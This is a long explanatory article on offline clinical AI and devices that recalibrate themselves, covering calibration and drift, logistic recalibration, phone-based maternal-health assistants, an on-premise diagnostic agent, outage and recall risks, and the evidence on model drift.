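# Offline clinical AI that recalibrates itself: benefits, risks and auditing

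## What offline operation and self-calibration mean

Clinical AI is software that turns a patient's data, such as vital signs, laboratory results or a scan, into a diagnosis, risk estimate or alarm that a clinician can act on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade and how people repair them.

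Some clinical AI runs without an internet connection, and some of it also changes its own settings as data come in, without human approval. People tend to discuss the two properties together because a maker has a motive to let a device retune itself when nobody can easily reach it to do so. But either property can occur without the other, since an offline system can have fixed settings and a cloud service can change its own every night.

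### Offline, on-premise and outage-tolerant

Offline operation means that the system runs entirely on local hardware and needs no internet connection after installation. The simplest case is a device with no connection at all, such as a handheld heart-rhythm reader in a remote clinic. The model, its settings and any logs are stored on the device. The maker can change the system only if someone brings a new version to the device, and the device receives case outcomes only if someone types them in.

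An on-premise system runs on the hospital's own servers. People often call this offline because no patient data go to a cloud, but the server may still be on a network. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a COVID-19 survival model designed so that it could run on a single workstation linked to the hospital's electronic records. Its computing is as local as the handheld reader's, but the link gives it laboratory values and, weeks later, records of which patients died, neither of which the handheld reader in the remote clinic receives.

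A connected device that tolerates outages behaves just like a sealed device while the link is down. When the link returns, it uploads its records and may download a new version. Because the maker can still monitor and change the device, this is not offline operation, even if it is marketed as such.

A system that keeps its data on site is not necessarily offline. In federated learning, as the FDA's digital health glossary describes it, each hospital trains a model on records that stay on site and sends only the model updates to a central server, which combines them. This requires a connection, and data from patients in other hospitals change each hospital's model.

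### Calibration, discrimination and drift

*Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) recommends using "model" to mean the output of running a learning algorithm on data. The model's weights are the numbers learned from that data. The software around the model is separate, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that a model can fail even when the software running it is perfectly written and documented.

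A risk model can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (also called the AUC or C-statistic), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is well calibrated but can't distinguish between patients.

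Checking either one requires labels, which are the confirmed outcomes or diagnoses used to check predictions. Labels can arrive late. Levy and colleagues had to wait 28 days for theirs because their model predicted 28-day survival.

Drift is a change over time in patients, instruments or practice that makes a model's outputs less accurate, and researchers have documented it in many clinical models. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of underlying change. In covariate shift, the patients differ but the relationship between their features and the outcome stays the same, as when a model trained on elderly people is used on a younger group. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In concept shift, the most troublesome of the three, the same features now go with a different outcome, perhaps because clinical guidelines changed.

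### Frozen and adaptive systems

A frozen model, which regulators call "locked", gives the same output for the same input until a person installs a new version. The FDA glossary contrasts this with a continual or adaptive model, which may give different outputs for the same input before and after a change. This suggests a simple test: running a saved set of old cases through the device today and again next year, and comparing the outputs.

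The test has to cover the whole device, not just the model inside it. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which an outer layer adjusts a locked model's scores after each new labelled patient. After their 500 simulated patients, the system's risk predictions had changed even though the inner model's weights had not.

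Self-calibration means that a system changes its own reference parameters using incoming data, with no person approving the change. A reference parameter is a stored value the system uses to assess new readings, such as a baseline, a threshold, a normal range or a calibration coefficient. The term "adaptive" is broader and can include supervised changes, since the FDA glossary describes changes that typically pass through a defined validation process. The updating program that Levy and colleagues describe is self-calibrating. It checks the latest 2,000 patients, moves forward 500 patients at a time, and adjusts the model whenever the calibration error passes a set limit. Levy and colleagues would prefer a clinician or developer to review the updates periodically, but the program makes them without requiring approval.

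Official documents acknowledge such systems but give little detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recognises in its specification TS 24971-2 that a medical model can learn continuously from patient data and modify its own parameters. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) warns in its April 2026 draft of *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* that adaptive models may call for additional considerations, which the draft does not claim to cover fully.

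### Four things a system can change by itself

**Sensor calibration** adjusts the conversion from a sensor's signal to the measurement a model uses, for instance from a voltage to a blood pressure. If a pressure sensor has started to read 5 mmHg high, subtracting 5 corrects the reading for everything that uses it. This does not adjust the model for changes in patients or treatment. Calibration also needs a known reference, such as opening the sensor to room air, where it should read zero. Without a reference, a run of high readings looks the same whether the sensor has drifted or the patients have got worse, and a device that "corrects" the readings in the second case removes the evidence that patients are worse.

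A self-calibrating system may adjust an alarm threshold or a patient's baseline. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical warning system that alerts a clinician when it forecasts a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg within 15 minutes. Lowering that threshold to 60 would produce alerts for fewer patients, which can reduce useless alarms, but it wouldn't make the forecasts any more accurate. A personal baseline can help when a population norm suits the patient badly, such as a standard pulse range applied to an endurance athlete. But it handles slow decline poorly. If the baseline is an average of the past month and the patient worsens over three months, the baseline shifts too, and the patient's readings may never differ from it enough to set off the alarm.

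The system can leave the model unchanged and adjust only the **mapping from score to probability**, so that a score previously reported as a 10% risk is now reported as 5%. This corrects risks that are too high, too low or too extreme, but it cannot correct how the model ranks patients by risk.

**The model's weights.** Retraining can fix problems that the other changes cannot. If a hospital adopts new rules for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history may stop predicting what it did before, and only a change to how the system uses that history will help. Strictly speaking, this goes beyond self-calibration because it changes the model itself rather than its reference values. It is also riskier. Feng and colleagues warn that complex updates are sensitive to noise and can overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of a small sample. Retraining on recent data alone can cause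 catastrophic forgetting, where new data overwrite what the model learned earlier. When Levy and colleagues re-estimated one of their models, a set of boosted decision trees, with all candidate predictors available, its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, was 0.736, compared with 0.762 when left unchanged.

An intermediate option, called revision, combines the old score with a few patient variables. In simulations where the data stayed stable after an initial shift, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues used revision to raise the average AUC from 0.767 to about 0.800 while keeping the original model locked.

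### Logistic recalibration

The standard way to change the mapping is logistic recalibration. It works on log-odds. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula is

logit(p′) = a + b logit(p)

where p is the model's original prediction and p′ the corrected one. To find a and b, an analyst (or the device) takes recent patients with known outcomes and fits a logistic regression with logit(p) as its only input. If the model was already perfectly calibrated, the fit returns a = 0 and b = 1, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out.

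With b held at 1, the intercept a multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, e to the power a. A negative a means that the model had been over-predicting. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, on hospitals with few resources, the intercept-only method adds one correction factor and leaves every original coefficient unchanged. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, on acute stroke, reserves this method for cases where the event rate seems to have changed.

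Adding a single constant to every patient's predicted log-odds corrects exactly for pure label shift. By Bayes' theorem, a patient's log-odds of disease are the log-odds in the population plus a term for how much more typical the patient's findings are of sick people than of well people. Pure label shift changes only the population log-odds, so it changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

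The slope b stretches or squeezes the predictions. A b below 1 means the predictions were too extreme, a common result of overfitting. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and a prediction of 10% becomes 25%. When b is not 1, the sign of a alone does not show whether the model over-predicted, because a is only the corrected log-odds for a patient the model scored at 50%.

A major limit of the method is that it keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk as long as b is positive. Levy and colleagues developed their model early in the pandemic, when about 23% of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in their data died within 28 days; among later patients the figure was about 11%. The average gap between predicted and observed risk had grown to about 12 percentage points. Recalibration cut it to 1.6 points, and changing only the intercept cut it to 2.1. The AUROC barely changed,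 going from 0.758 to 0.755, and the drop probably comes from pooling patients whom the system scored under different values of a and b. *Effect of model updating strategies on the performance of prevalent diabetes risk*, a South African study, found the same pattern in weaker models. Calibration improved in all of them, but after the intercept and slope updates one model's C-statistic was 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

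### An alarm that stops sounding

Take an invented device that estimates each inpatient's risk of sudden deterioration and sounds an alarm at 20% or more. Most patients on the ward score near 10%. Over recent months only 5% of them deteriorated, so the device adjusts its intercept and leaves the slope at 1:

a = logit(0.05) − logit(0.10) = −2.94 − (−2.20) ≈ −0.75

A patient whom the device would have scored at 30% last week now scores about 17%, because the logit of 0.30 is −0.85 and adding −0.75 gives about −1.60. That is below the 20% alarm threshold, so no alarm sounds. The same happens for every patient whose old score would have been between 20% and about 35%.

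Self-calibration can change a patient's care without changing the model's weights, the 20% alert threshold or the order in which patients are ranked. If it lowers a patient's estimated risk from above 20% to below it, a nurse who would have come to the bedside last week doesn't come, and nobody has told the ward about the change.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the event rate fell. If deterioration became rarer through label shift, 17% is the better estimate and the old alarm was unwarranted. But if better routine care halved events among low-risk patients and did nothing for the sickest, the patient's risk is still 30%, and the device has used data almost entirely from lower-risk patients to silence a correct alarm. Letting the slope vary as well would help only if the recent data included enough high-risk patients to estimate it, and this ward has few.

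Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) address this weakness in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. They argue that existing methods ignore the risk level at which clinicians will act, and one of their two alternatives prioritises good calibration around that level. For the invented device, this would mean fitting most closely near 20%, which is sensible but still requires data from some patients near that level. It also assumes that 20% was a judgement about real risk. If the hospital instead chose 20% because it produced a manageable number of alarms on the old scale, any recalibration, however accurate, quietly changes that policy.

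### The four positions

Running offline is a choice about network connection. A hospital can combine it with any one of the other three positions, which are competing views on who may change the system.

- Run the system offline, so that care does not depend on a link and patient data need not leave the site.
- Let the system recalibrate itself, so that its risk estimates keep up with its patients without waiting for a maker or a committee.
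- Freeze the system, so that patients get the version that people tested until a person installs another.
- Let the system change only within limits approved beforehand, as in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), under which the regulator authorises a list of future changes together with the device.

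## The case for running clinical AI without a connection

The case for offline operation starts with places where the internet connection is slow, expensive or missing. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to an International Telecommunication Union estimate cited in *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026). The paper's setting is Nigeria, which had about 75,000 maternal deaths in 2023, more than a quarter of the world's total. A pregnant woman there can't use a cloud assistant while the signal is down, but she can still use one stored on the phone. Bhattacharyya makes the same case for surgical information in *Offline Surgical QA with Decomposed Retrieval and Synthesis for Resource-Constrained Settings* (2026).

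### What local operation offers

Supporters cite availability as the main benefit, with response time close behind. For a bedside alarm, the main problem with a network is that the delay varies. Engineers can design around a steady delay of a fifth of a second, but not one that occasionally becomes half a minute. A system that writes text often runs slower locally than in the cloud, because a phone has far less computing power than a data centre, but the wait doesn't depend on the signal.

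Working offline also helps protect patients' privacy. If patient data never leave the site, nobody can steal them from a vendor's server and the vendor can't reuse them. A sealed device gives intruders fewer ways in, because it has no vendor login to steal and no open connection to probe. An on-premise system gets less of this benefit than people tend to assume, since an intruder who controls any computer on the hospital network may be able to reach the server too. Storing medical conversations on a phone creates a different risk, because phones are easy to steal.

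A local system can cost more or less than a connected one. It has no fee per question and uses no mobile data, but somebody has to buy, maintain and replace the hardware. A hospital that uses the system all day may save money, but a clinic that asks three questions a week probably won't.

The last benefit is control over the model version. A cloud vendor can replace the model behind a product at any time, and the hospital's tests of the old one then no longer apply. A model file on the hospital's own hardware stays the same until someone there changes it, or until the device recalibrates itself, if the maker built it to. For a hospital with a fast and reliable link, this control is probably a better reason to run AI locally than the risk of outages.

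### Fitting a model onto local hardware

Most of the risk models in the previous section would fit on almost any device. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients takes up less than a kilobyte. Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, are harder to fit because they contain billions of weights.

A model with 4 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), needs 8 gigabytes (GB) for the weights alone, which is more than the memory of many phones. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 2 GB.

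Storing the weights at lower precision is called quantisation. In a basic version, the software takes a small block of weights, picks a step size s, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q nearest to w/s. When the model runs, it uses s × q in place of w. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2, which the model uses as 0.2. Every weight within range is off by at most half a step. The file also stores one step size per block, and designers often keep the model's most sensitive parts at higher precision, so real files average more than four bits per weight.

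The weights must share memory with the operating system, which takes a large part, and with the model's working space, which grows with the length of the conversation. On the 6 GB Samsung phone that Okenla and colleagues tested, between 1.4 and 2.1 GB was free when the model began an answer, and their app used 1.5 to 1.8 GB at its peak. Because so little memory is left, such apps limit how much of a conversation the model can process.

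A small model also contains less medical knowledge. Developers try to make up for this with local retrieval. Before installation, they split clinical guidelines into short passages and store them on the device. The software then finds the passages that best match each question and gives them to the model with the question. It can match by shared words, which takes little computation, or use a second small model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If nothing on the device matches well, the software can't search the web instead.

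### Two assistants on phones

MAM-AI is an Android assistant for nurses in Zanzibar, who provide the midwifery care in the islands' public health facilities and often lack access to evidence-based guidance. Its partners include Harvard University and the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, according to the institute's newsletter. The nurse types a question, which never leaves the device. A model with 300 million weights compares the question with 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and picks the three closest. A second model, a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B, then writes an answer that cites those passages.

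Okenla and colleagues list MAM-AI's technical report as withdrawn, so its test results are only one developer's measurements. Other language models did all the marking, and no nurse had tried the system with patients. The developer measured a median wait of about 43 seconds on a high-end tablet's main processor and put the minimum memory at 6 GB. In 312 test cases from Kenya, the first version told the nurse to "see a doctor" about a third of the time. New instructions to the model cut that to 3%, though the marking model still rated about 16% of the answers as potentially harmful.

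In the developer's tests, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 made almost no difference to the share of expected key facts in the answers (32% at 16 bits and 33% at 4 bits). The size of the model made a large difference. Without retrieval, about 16% of the tablet model's answers were harmful, compared with between 6% and 9% for models with 26 to 33 billion weights, which need a server. If these results hold up, quantisation does little to reduce answer quality, and the main drawback is having to use a small model. Retrieval didn't make up for the model's size. The answers contained slightly fewer key facts with the guideline passages (28%) than without them (33%), although the citations do let a nurse check where a claim came from.

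HelpMum Africa's maternal-health assistant, built by Okenla and colleagues, is for pregnant women, new mothers, carers and community health workers. It stores 21,673 question-and-answer passages and finds them by matching words in the user's question, which saves the memory a second model would need. The team compared two ready-made models and chose Gemma 4 E2B over Qwen3.5 0.8B because Qwen kept losing track of what the user had said earlier, scoring 2.18 out of 4 for this against Gemma's 3.89. Gemma was slower, taking about 17 seconds per turn of conversation against Qwen's 8, and its peak memory use was higher, at 4.2 GB against 1.7 GB.

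That choice excluded cheaper phones. On an emulated phone with 4 GB of memory, Android killed Gemma at start-up. Qwen loaded but hadn't finished its first full answer with retrieval after ten minutes. Shorter compatibility checks on emulated 3 GB and 4 GB phones had succeeded, so a maker who stopped testing there could have advertised the app for phones that can't run it. Nobody tried a physical 4 GB phone, but the result is awkward for a system meant to reach women whom connected services miss, since many of them will own this kind of phone.

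All nine offline requests finished on the real 6 GB Samsung, with a median wait of 14.3 seconds. None used retrieval, so the full system could be slower.

Three clinicians reviewed 150 answers from the chosen model and accepted 147, meaning that their average rating was high enough. One of the three rejected answers had a critical error, flagged by a single reviewer. These results are less reassuring than they first look because the reviewers applied very different standards. One gave an average of 2.63 out of 4 for completeness, while the other two each gave 3.97. On safety, their coefficient of agreement was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

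Retrieval improved few answers here too. The software found usable passages for 74 of the 150 questions. Language-model judges rated 11 of those answers better than the same model's answers without passages, 52 about the same, and four worse because of what the passages contained. For the remaining seven, an answer got a lower rating on some point, but the cause was unclear. In one of the four worse cases, someone asked which maternal and newborn records to keep, the software returned a passage about nutrition, and the assistant answered about diet. Clinicians had checked that passage, so it was presumably accurate, but it didn't address the question.

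MAM-AI is offline in the sense defined earlier. HelpMum's assistant meets that definition only when uploading is switched off. It generates all its answers on the phone, but the app can upload stored conversations and usage records when the connection returns, and 46 of 47 such uploads succeeded in testing. With uploading on, the assistant is a connected device that tolerates outages, and the promise that data never leave the phone no longer holds.

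### An agent on a hospital server

The third system, which runs only on-premise, is an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a case in steps, requesting the history, examination findings and test results before it makes a diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 15 September 2026. According to *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance*, a trade-press report from ICT&health, the researchers ran four openly available models locally and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the cloud. On 551 cases covering seven conditions, accuracy was about 90.0% for the best local model, Qwen-3.5, and 90.7% for GPT-5.2.

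The difference is about four patients. With 551 cases, chance alone could move either figure up or down by roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show which is better, though a large gap on these seven conditions is unlikely. On a second set of 2,400 cases, covering four acute abdominal conditions, the agent reached 83.8%.

All of this was retrospective simulation, in which the agent worked through old cases whose answers were already on file and no patient's care depended on it. Both sets of cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a single hospital in Boston. A hospital with different patients and record-keeping habits can't assume it would get the same figure.

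The researchers also looked for a way to tell when the agent is likely to be right. They ran it several times on the same case and checked whether it reached the same diagnosis. The runs agreed closely enough in 49.4% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 98.9%. The remaining cases would go to a clinician.

Those repeated runs take a lot of computing for local hardware. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* that a hospital's own computers often have the capacity for only one run per case. (Sun works for Mindray, a medical-device maker.) They had the model run once and then, with its own diagnosis hidden, score whether it had collected enough evidence to support a diagnosis. In the half of the 551 cases with the highest scores, 98.9% of the diagnoses were correct. This matched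 the accuracy with five runs and used about a fifth of the computing.

Their results also show how much the choice of model matters. With a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, accuracy on the same 551 cases was 84.0%, about six points below the figure in the *Nature Medicine* study, though the two teams' set-ups differed, so size may not explain the whole gap. A harder test that spans many specialties gives a clearer comparison. On 274 cases from it, the 4-billion-weight model got 48% right, a 27-billion-weight model 67%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 73%. The claim that local AI nearly matches the cloud is fair for one large local model on seven common conditions, but not for a small model used on the full range of cases a clinic sees.

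### When the computers or the records fail

The two phone assistants and the agent on the hospital server all keep working when a cable is cut, which is the kind of outage most discussions are about. But some of the worst recent disruptions to hospitals had other causes.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The computers crashed, and many wouldn't restart until a technician repaired them by hand. Hospitals in several countries postponed appointments and operations, even though the internet was working throughout. An AI model installed on one of those computers would have stopped working too, and a doctor whose workstation had crashed couldn't have used it to reach a model on an unaffected server.

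But the same event is also a good argument for disconnection. The faulty update came through a channel that let an outside company change thousands of hospital computers at once. A computer that was offline that morning never received it and kept working.

Ransomware, where criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, causes a different kind of failure. After an attack in May 2024 on Ascension, a large US hospital chain, staff lost access to the electronic health record and worked on paper for weeks. Technicians usually disconnect servers during such attacks to stop the damage spreading, so even an undamaged AI server may be cut off from the doctors who use it and the results it needs.

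Missing results make a diagnostic model much less accurate. Qiu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-weight model on 181 patients with liver cancer, using records made before surgery to identify which of two types each patient had. It got 167 right with the complete record and 143 right without the imaging. Their safety procedure checks how a system does on a trial set of cases before letting it accept any diagnosis without review. When the imaging was missing, the procedure correctly sent every case to a clinician. In an outage that takes down the imaging archive, a well-designed local agent might therefore keep running but contribute almost nothing.

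The phone assistants would do better in such an outage because they need little information, and the nurse supplies it by looking at the patient and typing what she sees. A bedside monitor with its own sensor has the same advantage, but a system that reads twenty laboratory values from the hospital record does not, even if its model is stored on the device.

Neither the CrowdStrike outage nor the Ascension attack shows how many patients a local AI system would have helped. A hospital that wants AI for emergencies should list everything the system needs to give a useful answer, including power and the doctor's own screen, then switch those things off one at a time in a drill.

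### What a disconnected system gives up

Medical knowledge goes out of date, and a device can't receive updates while it is offline. If a health ministry changes its first-line malaria treatment, every offline phone will keep showing the old recommendation until someone installs a new set of passages. HelpMum's reviewers left some time-sensitive material out of the stored package, which avoids outdated answers but means the system can answer fewer questions.

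Security patches arrive late for the same reason. A flaw is harder to exploit without an internet connection, but most devices still have a USB port, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and people eventually connect them. A phone that has missed two years of updates is most vulnerable when someone puts it online to install the new guidelines.

Recalling a faulty model is the more frightening problem. During MAM-AI's development, a model the developer later rejected gave the dose of benzathine penicillin for syphilis as 250,000 units, when the standard dose is 2.4 million. Testing caught that error, but suppose a similar one had reached an assistant used in 200 clinics. A cloud vendor could correct it or switch the service off the same afternoon. If the clinics are offline and the maker's staff can visit eight a week, the last clinic gets the correction after 25 weeks, and the average clinic waits 13. The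 clinic figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any product that people have to update by hand. A phone call would help if the maker knows whom to call and the nurse who answers tells the others.

The maker may also never find out about the error. A sealed device sends back no record of the questions people asked or the answers it gave, so a fault that affects one patient in a thousand can look like a single odd case in each clinic. The lack of records also makes outside oversight much harder, especially if the device has been changing its own settings.

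### The case for staying connected

A connected service avoids most of these problems, and it can run a far larger model than any phone can. *Dual-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot for Women’s Health (HerCare)* (Zaman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-based chatbot that uses GPT-4 and material from the Mayo Clinic and women's health forums on Reddit. HerCare needs an internet connection, but the user's phone does hardly any of the computing. A woman with a 4 GB phone and a decent signal could use a service like HerCare, while HelpMum's assistant would probably fail to start on the same phone. Running offline therefore helps people without a connection but excludes some people with less powerful phones.

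The 243 women who completed the HerCare study rated the service highly for usability, but Zaman and colleagues did not formally check whether its answers were accurate. A large model in the cloud needs testing as much as a small one on a phone.

Connected services can also match some of the benefits that supporters credit to local ones. A hospital can require the vendor by contract to keep a particular model version available and give notice before retiring it. This is weaker than owning the model file, since vendors do retire old models, but it prevents the model from changing overnight without warning. A large cloud provider also has security specialists working around the clock, and may well protect a server better than a rural hospital with two IT staff.

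Privacy law generally doesn't require local processing, though people often say it does. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital give patient data to a cloud provider that signs an agreement to protect them. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, also allows outside processing under contract, with extra conditions when data leave the European Economic Area. Some countries and some contracts do require data to stay in a particular place, but a requirement to keep data in the country is much looser than one to keep them in the building. Qiu and colleagues write that privacy rules and related requirements "often motivate" hospitals to run models locally, which is more accurate than saying the rules require it. Local processing makes compliance simpler, which is a good reason to want it, but a hospital that prefers the cloud can usually find a lawful way to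 use it.

Some designs use both the phone and the cloud. In *EdgeCare* (2025), software on the phone anonymises the patient's information, and a cloud system then helps produce the answer. This gives the patient some privacy and access to a bigger model, but it doesn't work without a signal. It also relies on the software removing every identifying detail, and a rare disease plus the name of a village can identify someone even without their name.

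The decision depends mostly on what a site would have without local AI. For a nurse in a clinic with no signal, the alternative to a small offline model may be no guidance at all, so a model clearly worse than the best cloud service could still be worth having, provided its mistakes are not dangerous. A city hospital with two independent internet lines could use a better-maintained remote model, so it needs a stronger reason to run one locally than the chance of an outage. The best candidate is control over the version. The hospital could also run the model locally but keep a connection for warnings, patches and performance reports, with its own staff approving each new version before use. The vendor then couldn't change the model unannounced, and the hospital would still receive recall notices the day they are sent.

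## The case for letting a device recalibrate itself

At a rural clinic with no internet connection, the patients, the instruments and the way nurses work will keep changing after the maker's technician leaves, and nobody may come back for half a year. Meanwhile, the device's risk estimates could stop fitting the patients. Supporters of self-calibration argue that the device should correct itself using the new readings it already collects every day. A hospital has little need for this if its staff can test and install a new version every few months.

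Letting a device recalibrate itself makes sense only if models go out of date fast enough to matter and the device has a reliable standard to correct itself against. The evidence that models go out of date is good, though more mixed than people often suggest. Whether a reliable standard is available depends on the kind of device.

### How models go out of date

A small technical change can be enough to alter an AI's results. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. They describe a breast-screening AI that called back three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI itself hadn't changed. Other changes happen slowly, as when the bulbs in the light boxes used for eye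 tests dim with age and alter people's scores.

Sites also differ from the start. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an illness that inflames the blood vessels. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of the children at one Chinese hospital and 9.7% at another, so the researchers had to adjust the model's intercept for the second hospital.

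The best-known evidence on gradual drift is now old. Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and tested each on patients from the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models included logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, with C-statistics of about 0.75, but came to overestimate risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learning ones. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for deaths within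 30 days and also found that calibration drifted.

The drift can be much larger than that. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over that period while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end the model predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

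Recent studies show that newer models drift too. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of arrivals at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to test a model that estimated each child's chance of admission. The sum of these chances was the predicted number of beds needed that day. The hospital admits about 38 children a day through its emergency department. Without retraining, the model's average error rose from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the 2024 error was 1.8 beds. The AUROC of the model that was never retrained fell modestly, from 0.852 to 0.799, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed most of the problem.

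*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a tool that US veterans' hospitals use nationally to find patients at high risk of death or hospitalisation. The tool became less accurate between 2016 and 2021, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the hospitals' quality measures for palliative care depended on the tool's scores and also shifted, so a hospital's measured quality could change even when its care had not.

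Most of this drift is in the overall level of risk, which is the easiest kind to correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* studied intensive-care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 patient characteristics had a significantly different association with death in different periods. These changes partly cancelled out, so a fitted model tested on later patients still ranked them well and its calibration slope stayed near 1. Its error was that it predicted too many deaths overall. A device that could adjust only its intercept would have corrected most of that error, provided it received data on which patients had died.

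There is also some evidence that updating in response to drift works. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, compared incoming data with older data and updated a model when the two diverged. The updates improved the model's performance during the pandemic. The comparison didn't require outcomes, so a disconnected device could do that part on its own.

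### Could a person do it instead?

Some models hardly drift, or drift in ways that don't affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, covering about 370,000 cases. The models ranked patients as well in later years as in earlier ones, including during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the researchers estimated that using the models to make decisions remained just as beneficial. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software, so they had some interest in finding that the models held up. They also mention a sepsis model elsewhere whose alerts more than doubled during the pandemic, until the hospital switched it off.

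Two other results support the same conclusion. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model of cardiovascular risk in UK patients began to overpredict slightly as time passed. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted in-hospital death stayed effective for more than a year before their performance declined.

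If a model stays accurate for a year, a person can probably keep up with its updates. In the Perth study, Williams and colleagues tried ten retraining schedules. Averaged over the five years, the error was 2.6 beds a day with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly retraining, 3.5 with half-yearly retraining and 7.7 with none. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, and a hospital can easily find someone to approve twelve updates a year.

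The maker with 200 offline clinics in the earlier example could update each one about twice a year. In Perth, two updates a year gave roughly four-fifths of the improvement that weekly updates did. Drift in a rural clinic could be faster or slower than in Perth, but these figures weaken the claim that a disconnected device must either recalibrate itself or go badly out of date.

Scheduled visits can miss drift that happens between them. Davis and colleagues concluded from the kidney models that updates should respond to periods of rapid change, and a visit in January can't correct for an outbreak in March. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* also treats monitoring and repair as a continuing programme within a health system, which a large hospital can staff but a clinic with two nurses can't. One compromise is for the device to propose a correction for a nurse to approve.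 The device is then no longer recalibrating itself, but the result is nearly the same if the nurse can't judge the proposal and always accepts it.

A bigger problem with the argument for self-calibration is that the clinics that most need it have the least data. Levy and colleagues' program checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients. A clinic that sees 20 relevant patients a week would need almost two years to see that many. If it recalibrates after 200 patients instead, and ten of them had the event, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. A device that sets its intercept from those ten events may be correcting for drift or just responding to chance variation.

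Despite all this, some medical devices have been adjusting themselves safely for years, and it's worth looking at why they can.

### Blood-gas analysers

A blood-gas analyser measures the acidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide in a small blood sample, and often other substances such as lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Intensive-care staff use these machines day and night. Their sensors age, so the same electrical signal gradually corresponds to a different concentration.

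Many analysers recalibrate themselves using reference solutions sealed in a replaceable cartridge or pack. The maker has measured the concentration in each solution beforehand. At set times, the analyser pumps the solutions past the sensor, records the signal from each, and recalculates the conversion from signal to concentration. It uses the new conversion for patients' blood until the next recalibration.

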